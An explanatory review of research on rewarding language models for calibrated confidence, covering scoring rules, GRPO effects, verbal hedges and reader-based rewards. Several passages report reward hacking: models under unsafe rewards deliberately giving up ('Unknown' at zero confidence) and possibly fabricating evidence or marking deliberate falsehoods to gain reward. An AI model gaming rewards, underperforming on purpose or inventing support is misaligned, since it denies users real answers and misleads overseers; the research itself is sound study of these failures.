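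Damani and colleagues saw the log score fail in a toy task. Their model saw up to five draws from a set of options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer, −1. With the log score, it gave −1 with zero confidence almost every time, so it had perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it made real predictions, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

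On HotpotQA, the log score did not cause a collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%, a little below RLCR's 62.1%. A reward for calibration alone did cause a collapse, even though the model had already been through RLVR. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Applying the reward only to the analysis and confidence, not the reasoning or answer, prevented this. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53.

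In July 2026, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found clearer evidence of deliberate failure. It compared rewards on four datasets, mostly with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, and split the results by difficulty. The table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
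|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and log score at about a fifth of the weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this, because giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. By the end of training, some models were answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

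The exploit appeared on only some datasets. The same doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but had almost no effect on BigMath, even on problems the model got right less than a third of the time, possibly because a model can only learn to give up if it sometimes does so during training. A successful run with an unsafe reward is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be safe, and developers should check accuracy on hard questions separately.

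Safe rules can still differ in how heavily they penalize different mistakes. The Brier score penalizes overstating and understating confidence equally: at p = 0.6, an error of 0.2 in either direction lowers the expected score by 0.04. The same comparison includes a Brier–log hybrid, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the hybrid, overstating by 0.2 lowers the expected score by 0.077, while understating by 0.2 lowers it by 0.038. Models trained with it were generally less overconfident than models trained with rules that penalize overstatement lightly.

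This tilt may reduce accuracy. In theory, the hybrid gives the model no reason to fail deliberately, yet on DeepMath accuracy fell from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy problems and from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard ones. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, has an expected reward of only 0.05 under the hybrid, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 when only correctness is rewarded. Such small rewards for difficult attempts may have slowed learning, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

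### When the training algorithm undoes the score

A proper scoring rule can also lose its guarantee when the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Standard GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

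Suppose a group has two answers, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. One states 60% confidence and the other 100%. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the answer with the higher reward and lowers the other by the same fixed amount, however far apart their rewards were. The overconfident answer has the higher reward whenever it is right, which is 60% of the time. The algorithm therefore reinforces it more often than the honest one, although its average reward is lower, at 0.20 against 0.36. Larger groups weaken this effect because the standard deviation then depends less on any single answer.

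*EmoCaliber* (2025), a study of models that interpret emotions in images, reports this kind of failure. With RLCR's Brier penalty and standard GRPO, most stated confidences ended up above 0.9. The researchers blamed GRPO's division, which magnifies small differences when a group's rewards are similar. They fixed the problem by removing the division and switching to a log-based score. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each helped. Damani and colleagues had also left out the division, and used groups of 32.

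### Settling on a few confidence values

A model can earn much of the calibration reward without learning to tell its good answers from its bad ones. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had a Brier score of 0.37 after RLVR and 0.21 after RLCR. Lowering every stated confidence to the model's average accuracy would have brought the score down to about 0.24, which is roughly 80% of the improvement.

In that run, the model did use the full range of confidence. But in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems, and the model kept using a few high confidence values. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier mathematics benchmark, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

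The starting model explains much of this. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models gave fewer than 5% of their responses a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers got high values too. Reinforcement learning rewards only the values a model samples, so a value it never states can't improve. As with hedged and plain answers in training without a KL penalty, a better-than-average reward raises a value's score faster when the model already states that value more often. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model can state either 0.95 or 0.60. Stating 0.60 gets more reward on average, but if the model does so only 3% of the time, the score for 0.60 rises about a ninth as fast as it would if the model used both values equally often.

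In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found the same obstacle when they measured confidence differently, as the probability a model assigns to the word that gives its decision. Reinforcement learning had almost no lower-confidence decisions to reinforce, because in 64 samples per question, between 95% and nearly 100% of the decisions had a probability above 0.99, whether or not they were correct.

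Wang and colleagues teach the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the outcome of that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across its answers is still 0.6. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, they then select training examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns low confidence from its wrong answers but doesn't learn to copy their reasoning.

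Wang and colleagues report that this preparation improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers under five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar. The reward alone may therefore not be enough, because a model that almost never expresses doubt first has to practise doing so.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

The theory behind RLCR assumes that a model can choose its answer and its confidence separately, but in practice the same parameters produce both. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that standard GRPO also gives every token in a response the same credit. If all the answers in a group are right, the one with the lowest confidence gets a below-average reward, and training makes both its reasoning and its stated confidence less likely, even if the reasoning was sound. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the gradients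 for accuracy and calibration conflict.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison between RLVR and RLCR and found larger losses than Damani and colleagues had. Their own method, RL-ARC, has the model state a second confidence during its reasoning and adds a penalty that depends on that confidence.

| Training | Tested on | Accuracy: RLVR, RLCR, RL-ARC | ECE: RLVR, RLCR, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
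| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 56.9%, 54.8%, 56.5% | 0.40, 0.22, 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Other tasks | 47.6%, 46.0%, 47.3% | 0.50, 0.20, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Mathematics | 66.6%, 66.0%, 66.1% | 0.32, 0.16, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Other tasks | 47.2%, 51.0%, 51.6% | 0.48, 0.22, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | Mathematics | 59.5%, 52.1%, 56.7% | 0.35, 0.29, 0.25 |
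| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | Other tasks | 40.5%, 42.1%, 43.3% | 0.53, 0.28, 0.19 |

RLCR lost accuracy on mathematics with all three models, from 0.6 points with Qwen3-8B to 7.4 with the distilled Llama. On other tasks, it beat RLVR with two of the three. The mathematics average includes two competition sets, AIME24 and AIME25, with only 30 problems each, so a difference of a point or two may depend on very few problems, but the drop for Llama is too large to explain that way.

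RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy and had the lowest ECE in every row. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to (a − r)² when the answer is right and to r² when it is wrong, where a is confidence in the answer and r is confidence in the reasoning. In tests of the two penalties on the other tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty on wrong answers accounted for the better calibration, cutting ECE from 0.20 to 0.15 by itself. Both penalties raised accuracy.

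But RL-ARC's reward is no longer a proper score for the confidence in the answer. Suppose both penalties have weight 0.5 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating about 54% confidence in the answer and 32% in the reasoning, because the second penalty further reduces the reward for high confidence. Lowering stated confidence brings it closer to accuracy in models that remain overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, but it would worsen calibration in a model that was already calibrated.

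Yaldiz and colleagues also report a conflict, but between two training methods. Supervised training on correct decisions produced much better calibrated probabilities than RLVR, though accuracy was about 3 points lower on average. The supervised models answered without reasoning first, which could explain the lower accuracy, so the result doesn't show that a calibration reward reduces accuracy.

These results suggest that the downside is usually small but depends on the model. The largest model in these comparisons had about 8 billion parameters, and it isn't known whether the downside shrinks or grows in much larger ones.

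### Abstention as the coarsest hedge

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, which is in effect a confidence scale with two levels. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading discourages even this. Most benchmarks score answers as RLVR does, with no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

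Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the question and penalise wrong answers to match it. Suppose the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, so answering earns p − (1 − p)k on average. The model should be indifferent between answering and abstaining when p equals t. Setting t − (1 − t)k to zero gives

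k = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Right-or-wrong grading has no penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of 0, so a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to change their scoring, because developers optimise for those. The same rule can also serve as a training reward.

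RLCR's reward is the threshold rule's reward added up over all thresholds, with a suitable weight on each. If a model with confidence q is asked the same question at every threshold between 0 and 1, it should answer at every threshold below q and abstain at the rest. Suppose each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t). The total for a right answer is then the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to q, or 1 − (1 − q)². For a wrong answer, the penalty t/(1 − t) times the weight is 2t, so the total is the integral of −2t over the same range, or −q². These two totals are RLCR's rewards. Weighting every threshold equally gives the Brier–log hybrid instead. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that any such weighting gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

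A single abstention threshold teaches a model much less about its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so the model only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. They then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA matched RLCR's at 62.1%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, ten times RLCR's.

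The threshold also helps explain why some models answered "Unknown" under a doubled Brier penalty. That reward favours giving up when the chance of being right is below 50%, a threshold that nobody chose or stated. When the necessary paragraphs are missing, "Unknown" may be the most honest reply. But a model that gives up on a hard question during training also stops practising it, as Damani and colleagues warn, and may never learn to answer it.

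## How can words such as "probably" be scored?

A calibration reward compares a number with the outcome, and "probably" isn't a number. Developers can look the word up in a list that assigns a probability to each such word, or show the text to a reader and score the reader's forecast.

### Looking the phrase up

Psychologists have asked people what probability they take phrases such as "probably" to mean, and researchers can turn the answers into a list of phrases and their probabilities. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a short list from a 1990 study by Thomas Wallsten to test biographies written by language models. Anthropic's language model Claude 2 assigned a probability to each claim and extended the list to phrases that weren't on it.

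A training reward could use the same kind of list, which might assign 0.95 to a plain statement and 0.70 to "probably". A program would find the phrase attached to each claim, check the claim against an answer key and apply the Brier score.

| Chance that the claim is true | Average penalty, plain statement | Average penalty, "probably" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3625 | 0.2500 |
| 80% | 0.1825 | 0.1700 |
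| 82.5% | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 90% | 0.0925 | 0.1300 |

"Probably" becomes the better choice once the chance drops below 82.5%, which is halfway between the two values. Under the Brier score, the phrase whose value is nearest to the true chance always scores best, so adding "possibly" at 0.40 would create another switching point at 55%. Under a logarithmic score, "probably" would be the better choice over a slightly wider range, up to about 85%.

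Unlike a masked reward, this one gives different scores to the hedged and plain versions of a claim, and which version scores higher depends on whether the claim is true. Adding "probably" to a true claim lowers the score by 0.0875 points, while leaving it off a false claim lowers the score by 0.4125.

The value for plain statements matters most, because it determines how often the model should hedge. Band and colleagues count a plain statement as 100% confident, which would move the switching point to 85%. But people in an earlier study placed one plain sentence between 70% and 85%. A value of 80% would move the switching point to 75%, so the model would state many more doubtful claims without a hedge.

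### Readers disagree about what a phrase means

A list assigns one probability to each phrase, but one reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 85%. If both take a plain statement to mean 95%, "probably" is the better wording for the first reader only when the claim's chance of being true is below 75%, and for the second when it is below 90%. At 80%, the plain statement is better for the first reader and "probably" is better for the second, so the model can't choose the best wording for both.

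*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents the confidence a statement conveys as a range of probabilities that readers might take from it. It uses a Beta distribution with parameters α and β (unrelated to the KL penalty's β). The mean, α/(α + β), is the average reading, and α + β measures how closely readers agree. With α = 7 and β = 3, the average reading is 70% and the standard deviation is about 14 points. With α = 70 and β = 30, the average is the same but the standard deviation is under 5 points.

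This disagreement affects what a reward teaches. If readers' interpretations have mean μ and variance σ², and the claim has probability p of being true, the Brier penalty averaged over readers is

(μ − p)² + σ² + p(1 − p)

The extra term, σ², penalizes ambiguity. Suppose half of readers take "probably" as 55% and half as 85%, while all take a plain statement as 95%. The average reading of "probably" is still 70%, but the switching point falls from 82.5% to 78%. A reward based on many readers would therefore produce fewer hedges than one based on the average meaning of each phrase. It would also favour "I'm 70% sure" over "probably" whenever readers agree more closely about the number.

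Yeh and colleagues also object to lists of separate words because cues interact. A sentence may contain both "I believe" and "almost certainly", and readers respond to the whole sentence.

### Models don't use phrases consistently either

Disagreement between people over what "probably" means would matter less if a model always used the word for the same degree of confidence, since its users could then learn what it meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, a Yale study from May 2026, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

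The researchers estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many didn't contradict it. They averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase. If the average for "I think" is 0.6 on one set of questions, the model should also be about 60% confident when it writes "I think" elsewhere.

A phrase's average differed from the model's confidence in each sentence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set. For GPT-5, the difference rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

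The models did better at keeping phrases in the same order. The rank correlation between sets (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. The table shows the five models for which the study highlights results with only actual hedges included.

| Model | Error, same question set | Error, different set | Rank correlation, unhedged sentences included | Rank correlation, hedges only |
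|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For four of the five models, much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Qwen3 32B's confidence could be judged partly from whether it hedged, but much less from which hedge it chose. Telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty didn't help. It made the average confidence behind different phrases more alike in all four models tested with this prompt.

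The same phrase also tended to come with higher internal confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. "Probably" could therefore reflect more confidence on an easy question than on a hard one, and a reader who sees only the answer can't correct for this.

The study tested released models that had not been trained to use phrases consistently, so its results are a baseline for such training. A reward could teach a model to reserve "probably" for claims with about a 70% chance of being true. However, training on trivia alone may not teach it to use the word that way in medicine.

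### Scoring the reader's forecast

Band and colleagues score what a reader concludes from the whole text, so they don't have to assign a fixed meaning to each phrase. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts.

For example, a doctor might ask a model for a clinical note z and later have to answer a question x that wasn't in the request, such as which condition the patient has. The doctor's forecast f(x, z) gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for this reader if answers given a 60% probability are right 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A weaker version requires this only for the answer with the highest probability in each forecast.

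The definition covers long texts with many claims, because different questions test different parts of the text. Calibration also depends on the reader, since a model can be calibrated for readers who take "probably" to mean 70% and miscalibrated for those who take it to mean 90%.

Calibrated forecasts let readers correctly estimate the expected harm of a decision. Suppose treating the wrong condition does 10 units of harm and waiting for a test does 3. If the note supports a 60% forecast for condition A, treating A immediately does 4 units of harm on average, so the doctor should wait for the test. If the note instead states that the patient has condition A, the doctor expects no harm from treating A and does so, but the average harm is still 4 units.

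### How the training works

Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. Another language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph on the same topic, so the model being trained never received the original question.

They first needed a model that expressed some doubt, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen wording that the model already produces. In a stage they call summary distillation, the original model wrote eight paragraphs for each request, and Claude 2 combined them into one summary that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would express high confidence in Alt-J and mention Blur as a remote possibility. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on the requests paired with their summaries,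 using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The resulting model could express different degrees of confidence in a single attempt.

Next they needed a reader that took little enough compute to run on every training example. They had Claude 2 read 20,000 paragraphs and make forecasts. They told it to ignore what it already knew about the answer, so that its forecast would depend on the text. They then trained two smaller models to imitate Claude 2, which together form the surrogate reader. One lists the possible answers that a paragraph gives to the question, and the other estimates how likely each answer is, according to the paragraph.

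The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate reader gives to the right answer y, with a correction:

R = log f(x, z)_y − λ |1 − Σ f(x, z)_y′| + C

The sum runs over all the answers the reader finds. It is included because the second model judges each answer separately, so it might give 90% each to two answers that can't both be right. Without the correction, training would favour text that made the reader overestimate everything. Doubling all the probabilities would gain log 2, or about 0.69 points. With λ at 5, the value the researchers used, a total of 200% loses 5 points, so inflating the forecast lowers the reward. They prove that any λ above 1 makes the reward a proper scoring rule. They also added C, a constant of 5 points, to reduce exploitation of the reward.

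The reward encourages more than hedging. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the right answer is Alt-J and a 40% chance that it is Blur. The reader gives no probability to answers the text doesn't name, and the researchers treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001 to keep the logarithm finite. The table shows the results of applying the published formula, without C, to four texts.

| What the reader takes from the text | Average reward |
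|---|---|
| Alt-J at 60%, Blur at 40% | −0.67 |
| Alt-J at 100% | −3.68 |
| Alt-J at 60%, nothing else named | −5.99 |
| No answer named | −14.21 |

A model scores best by naming the alternatives and dividing the probability between them. A bare "probably Alt-J" scores worse than a plain "Alt-J", because it leaves 40% of the probability unassigned and doesn't help when the answer is Blur. "I don't know" scores worst. Band and colleagues regard abstention as a poor outcome because it gives the reader no candidates to consider. But for a question such as a stranger's birthday, which has hundreds of possible answers, a model can't list them all, and a guess would score higher than an honest "I don't know". The surrogate reader is a trained model and may not follow the formula exactly.

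The training also includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, measured against the model that summary distillation produced. Under a masked reward, this penalty would keep the model's hedging as it was, but here the hedged and plain versions of a claim earn different rewards, so the hedging can change. At the optimum, a gain of 0.1 points in average reward makes a text about 2.7 times as likely relative to its alternatives.

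### What the tests found

Band and colleagues compared their model with a version of Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, without expressing confidence. For trivia and science questions, each model wrote a paragraph and a reader used it to answer the question. Claude 2 split 500 biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

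| Test | Trained for correctness | After summary distillation | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| SciQ (school and college science), simulated reader | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine), simulated reader | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
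| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

Calibration improved in every test without a loss of accuracy. The tests included science questions and biographies, which the model hadn't trained on, so it had learned something more general than how to hedge about trivia. It also did well against a method that used much more computation, in which Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs for each test question and Claude 2 summarised them. That method's ECE was 0.11 on TriviaQA and 0.30 on SciQ, so the model had learned more from the reward than how often its own claims recur.

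Most of the improvement over the correctness-trained model came from summary distillation, before the reader's forecasts were used. Reinforcement learning reduced ECE further in every test. With human readers, though, the 95% confidence intervals before and after this step overlap (0.135–0.192 and 0.091–0.145).

Real readers might also find the correctness-trained model better calibrated than its score suggests, because the researchers fixed its confidence at 100%, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. If readers gave its plain text 80% confidence instead, its ECE would be about 0.17 on TriviaQA and 0.40 on the biographies. The fully trained model would still have a lower ECE on both, but by much less, and summary distillation alone would have no advantage on TriviaQA.

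Band and colleagues also charted the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. On TriviaQA, the model used a wide range of levels, and its accuracy stayed close to its confidence across them, so its hedges helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

The model was less well calibrated outside trivia. Its accuracy fell from 65% on TriviaQA to 39% on BioASQ, but it seems to have stayed about as confident. Adding accuracy to ECE again gives an estimate of average confidence, which was about 75% on TriviaQA and 73% on BioASQ.

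Accuracy on the biographies rose partly because the hedging models made vaguer claims, which are more likely to be true. For example, a hedging model wrote with certainty that Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer, had "a profound impact" on the development of the cars. The correctness-trained model gave dates and teams for his career instead.

Llama 2 is now an old model, and stronger models may need less training of this kind. In the same tests, GPT-4 reached an ECE of 0.12 on TriviaQA after seeing eight examples of summaries with confidence statements, and it was right 80% of the time. On BioASQ, its ECE was 0.28, lower than that of the trained Llama 2.

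Much of the doubt in the trained model's text was also expressed as numbers. The Byrne biography contains "with 75% confidence" and "with 50% likelihood" alongside "I believe". Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the confidence statements are percentages and leave ambiguous phrases to future work. Their reward encourages percentages, since a reader can copy "75%" into a forecast without interpreting it. Their results therefore show that developers can train a model to place doubt accurately in running text, but are weaker evidence that it can learn to use "probably" accurately.

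### Training against a listener

A reader's reaction can also be as simple as accepting or rejecting an answer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to sound convincing when they were right and unconvincing when they were wrong.

One model, the speaker, gave ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second model, the listener, read each response and estimated how likely it was to accept the answer. Telling the listener to ignore its own knowledge didn't work well, so the researchers removed every mention of the answer from the responses. This is the reverse of masking, because the listener sees the hedges and tone but not the claim.

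A program then checked the answer and ranked the four possible outcomes:

- Best were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that it rejected, which counted as equally good.
- Next was a right answer that the listener rejected.
- Worst was a wrong answer that the listener accepted.

The researchers used these rankings to form about 14,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They trained the speaker on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely without a separate reward model.

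The ranking is designed to favor caution. If the three levels were worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points, the speaker should sound sure only when its chance of being right was above two-thirds. It gains nothing by distinguishing a 70% chance from a 95% chance, so the method gives a coarser signal than a reward based on a probability forecast.

With the simulated listener, the largest gains were in AUROC, which rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral 7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. Both were base models, which haven't had a developer's usual training for conversation. AUROC rose less for the conversational version of Llama 3 70B, from 0.61 to 0.70. Prompting alone, by asking that version for a confidence score, gave an AUROC of 0.69 and a better ECE (0.09 against 0.15). A model that already follows instructions well may therefore have less to gain.

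Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had five annotators read Mistral 7B's answers to 100 trivia questions and decide whether to accept them. After questions whose answers the annotators already knew were excluded, 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one remained. The annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, a fall of 47%. They accepted almost as many right answers after training (30) as before (31).

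Some of that fall may have come from refusals. The trained model gave no answer to 25% of the questions in the larger automatic test, compared with under 1% for the original. At that rate it would have declined about 20 of the 78 questions, which is more than the drop of 15 in the errors that people accepted. Declining to answer can be the right response, but it doesn't show that people understood the hedges. The training data contained no abstentions, so the model apparently extended its training in sounding unsure to saying that it didn't know.

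Training also changed the tone of the answers. In 100 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, without knowing which model had written them, the trained model hedged more when it was wrong and gave slightly more detail when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it replied "December", claimed 100% confidence and gave as its reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A listener responds to the whole answer, including these changes in tone and detail, most of which a list of phrases would miss.

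However, rewarding tone can also reward invented evidence. Language models sometimes support an answer with a made-up memory, such as having seen a film at the cinema. If this makes the listener more willing to accept a right answer, the ranking rewards it just as it would an honest "I'm sure", because the method checks only whether the final answer is right, not whether the reasons are true.

### Do simulated readers stand in for real ones?

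Both methods train against a model of a reader, so they could produce text that works on the model but not on people. The human tests suggest they didn't. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that were accepted.

| Trained model | Measure | Simulated reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, summary distillation only | ECE | 0.17 | 0.16 |
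| Llama 2 7B, with reinforcement learning | ECE | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B, before LACIE | Precision | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B, after LACIE | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, before LACIE | Recall | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, after LACIE | Recall | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Tests with people and with simulated readers gave closely matching results for how well calibrated the Llama 2 models were. In both kinds of test, LACIE also made Mistral 7B's accepted answers more reliable. But recall fell sharply with the simulated listener and barely changed with people. In this case the simulation overstated the drop in recall, which is safer than understating it.

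These tests don't settle the matter for ordinary hedges. The agreement about Llama 2 is most easily explained by its use of percentages, which people and models are likely to read the same way. LACIE's human test involved five people and fewer than 80 answers per model. Both tests also had readers rely on the text alone. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they knew, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded the questions that annotators could answer. In ordinary use, people combine a model's hedges with their own knowledge and their experience of the model's past mistakes.

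A reward based on one simulated reader also teaches the model to write for that reader. If the simulated reader takes "probably" to mean 70% and a hospital's staff take it to mean 85%, training would make the model sound overconfident to the staff. Developers could use several simulated readers that interpret phrases differently, but ambiguous phrases would then earn less reward, which would push the model further towards using numbers.

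### Scoring numbers and translating them into words

Some later work has dealt with ambiguity by giving up on phrases. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference material and also scores it from 0 to 10. After dividing both scores by 10 to give confidence c and factuality f, the reward for a sentence depends on

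f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

This term is highest when c equals f. It falls steeply for a confident falsehood, but a false sentence marked 0 gets the same reward as a true one marked 10. Used alone, the term would allow the model to write deliberate falsehoods and mark them 0, as some models did under the unsafe rewards for short answers. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informative, correctly formatted answers, and kept a KL penalty. They report that answers remained as long and as accurate as before.

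The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it scored sentences in fixed texts, so that differences in content couldn't affect the comparison. The training questions came from WildHallucinations, a collection of topics from real chatbot conversations. Each cell gives the Brier score, ECE and the rank correlation between confidence and factuality.

| Method | WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA (people, places, films and companies) |
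|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.11, 0.06, 0.09 | 0.21, 0.24, 0.01 | 0.22, 0.24, 0.05 |
| Supervised training | 0.09, 0.15, 0.51 | 0.17, 0.26, 0.56 | 0.18, 0.26, 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.06, 0.03, 0.57 | 0.09, 0.04, 0.65 | 0.11, 0.06, 0.63 |

With prompting alone, the model had a good ECE on WildHallucinations, but its scores had almost no relation to which sentences were true. Supervised training produced scores that helped distinguish true sentences from false ones but were badly calibrated. Reinforcement learning improved both calibration and the ability to distinguish true sentences from false ones, including on the two datasets the model hadn't trained on.

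Zhang and colleagues chose numbers because a program can read them easily, for instance to show only sentences that score above a threshold. They left Band and colleagues' method out of their comparison because, they argued, doubt expressed in words doesn't suit automatic measurement. We therefore can't tell from their results whether words or numbers work better for readers. Writing a score after every sentence is unusual, and a separate program or editor would have to turn the scores into ordinary hedges.

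Yeh and colleagues built an editor that rewrites the hedges in a finished answer without retraining the model that wrote it. They first made a lexicon of hedging phrases by inserting each phrase into a set of sentences and having three small language models rate how confident the results sounded. The lexicon represents each phrase as a Beta distribution, which records the phrase's average confidence rating and how much the ratings varied.

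The editor starts with an estimate of the model's confidence, taken from the answer's wording, the probabilities the model gave to its words, or agreement among 20 sampled answers. It adjusts the estimate using questions with known answers, then finds the five phrases in the lexicon that best match it. Another language model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

This reduced ECE by 38–59% when the adjustment and the test used the same question set, and by 12–62% when they used different sets. Agreement among samples worked best overall. Without the lexicon, when the rewriting model received only the target distribution and had to choose its own hedges, the confidence readers perceived matched the target much less closely.

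The editor has the same weakness as the other methods, because language models evaluate its answers. The three models that rated the phrases for the lexicon also judged the rewritten answers, so part of the improvement may reflect how these particular models interpret the phrases. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, but didn't ask people to read the rewritten answers.

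Their second measure, Faithfulness Divergence, would also be risky as a training reward. It estimates how surprised readers would be to learn the truth, and gives more weight to surprise when readers agree about what the text meant. Lower scores are better. In one comparison, confidently worded wrong answers scored 2.93 when readers interpreted them consistently, while wrong answers that sounded somewhat less confident scored 0.49 when readers disagreed widely about their meaning. A model trained on this measure might learn to use vague phrases for claims that are likely to be wrong, whereas the Brier score averaged over readers penalises vagueness.

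## Can answers be rated without their hedges while the hedges earn a separate reward?

A combined reward can hide hedges from raters who dislike them and still pay the model for hedging the right claims. The rater judges the masked answer, a program checks the confidence expressed in the original answer against an answer key, and training uses the sum:

R = r(x, c) + w · S(q, z)

Here r(x, c) is the rating of the content c without its hedges, q is the confidence the original wording expresses, and z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. S is a calibration score, such as the negative Brier penalty −(q − z)², and w is its weight.

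### How the sum restores the incentive

When w is 0, this is an ordinary masked reward, and the optimal policy hedges each claim as often as the reference model did. When w is positive, the hedged and plain versions of a claim still get the same rating but different calibration scores. If a hedge raises the calibration score by d on average, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of hedging by exp(wd/β).

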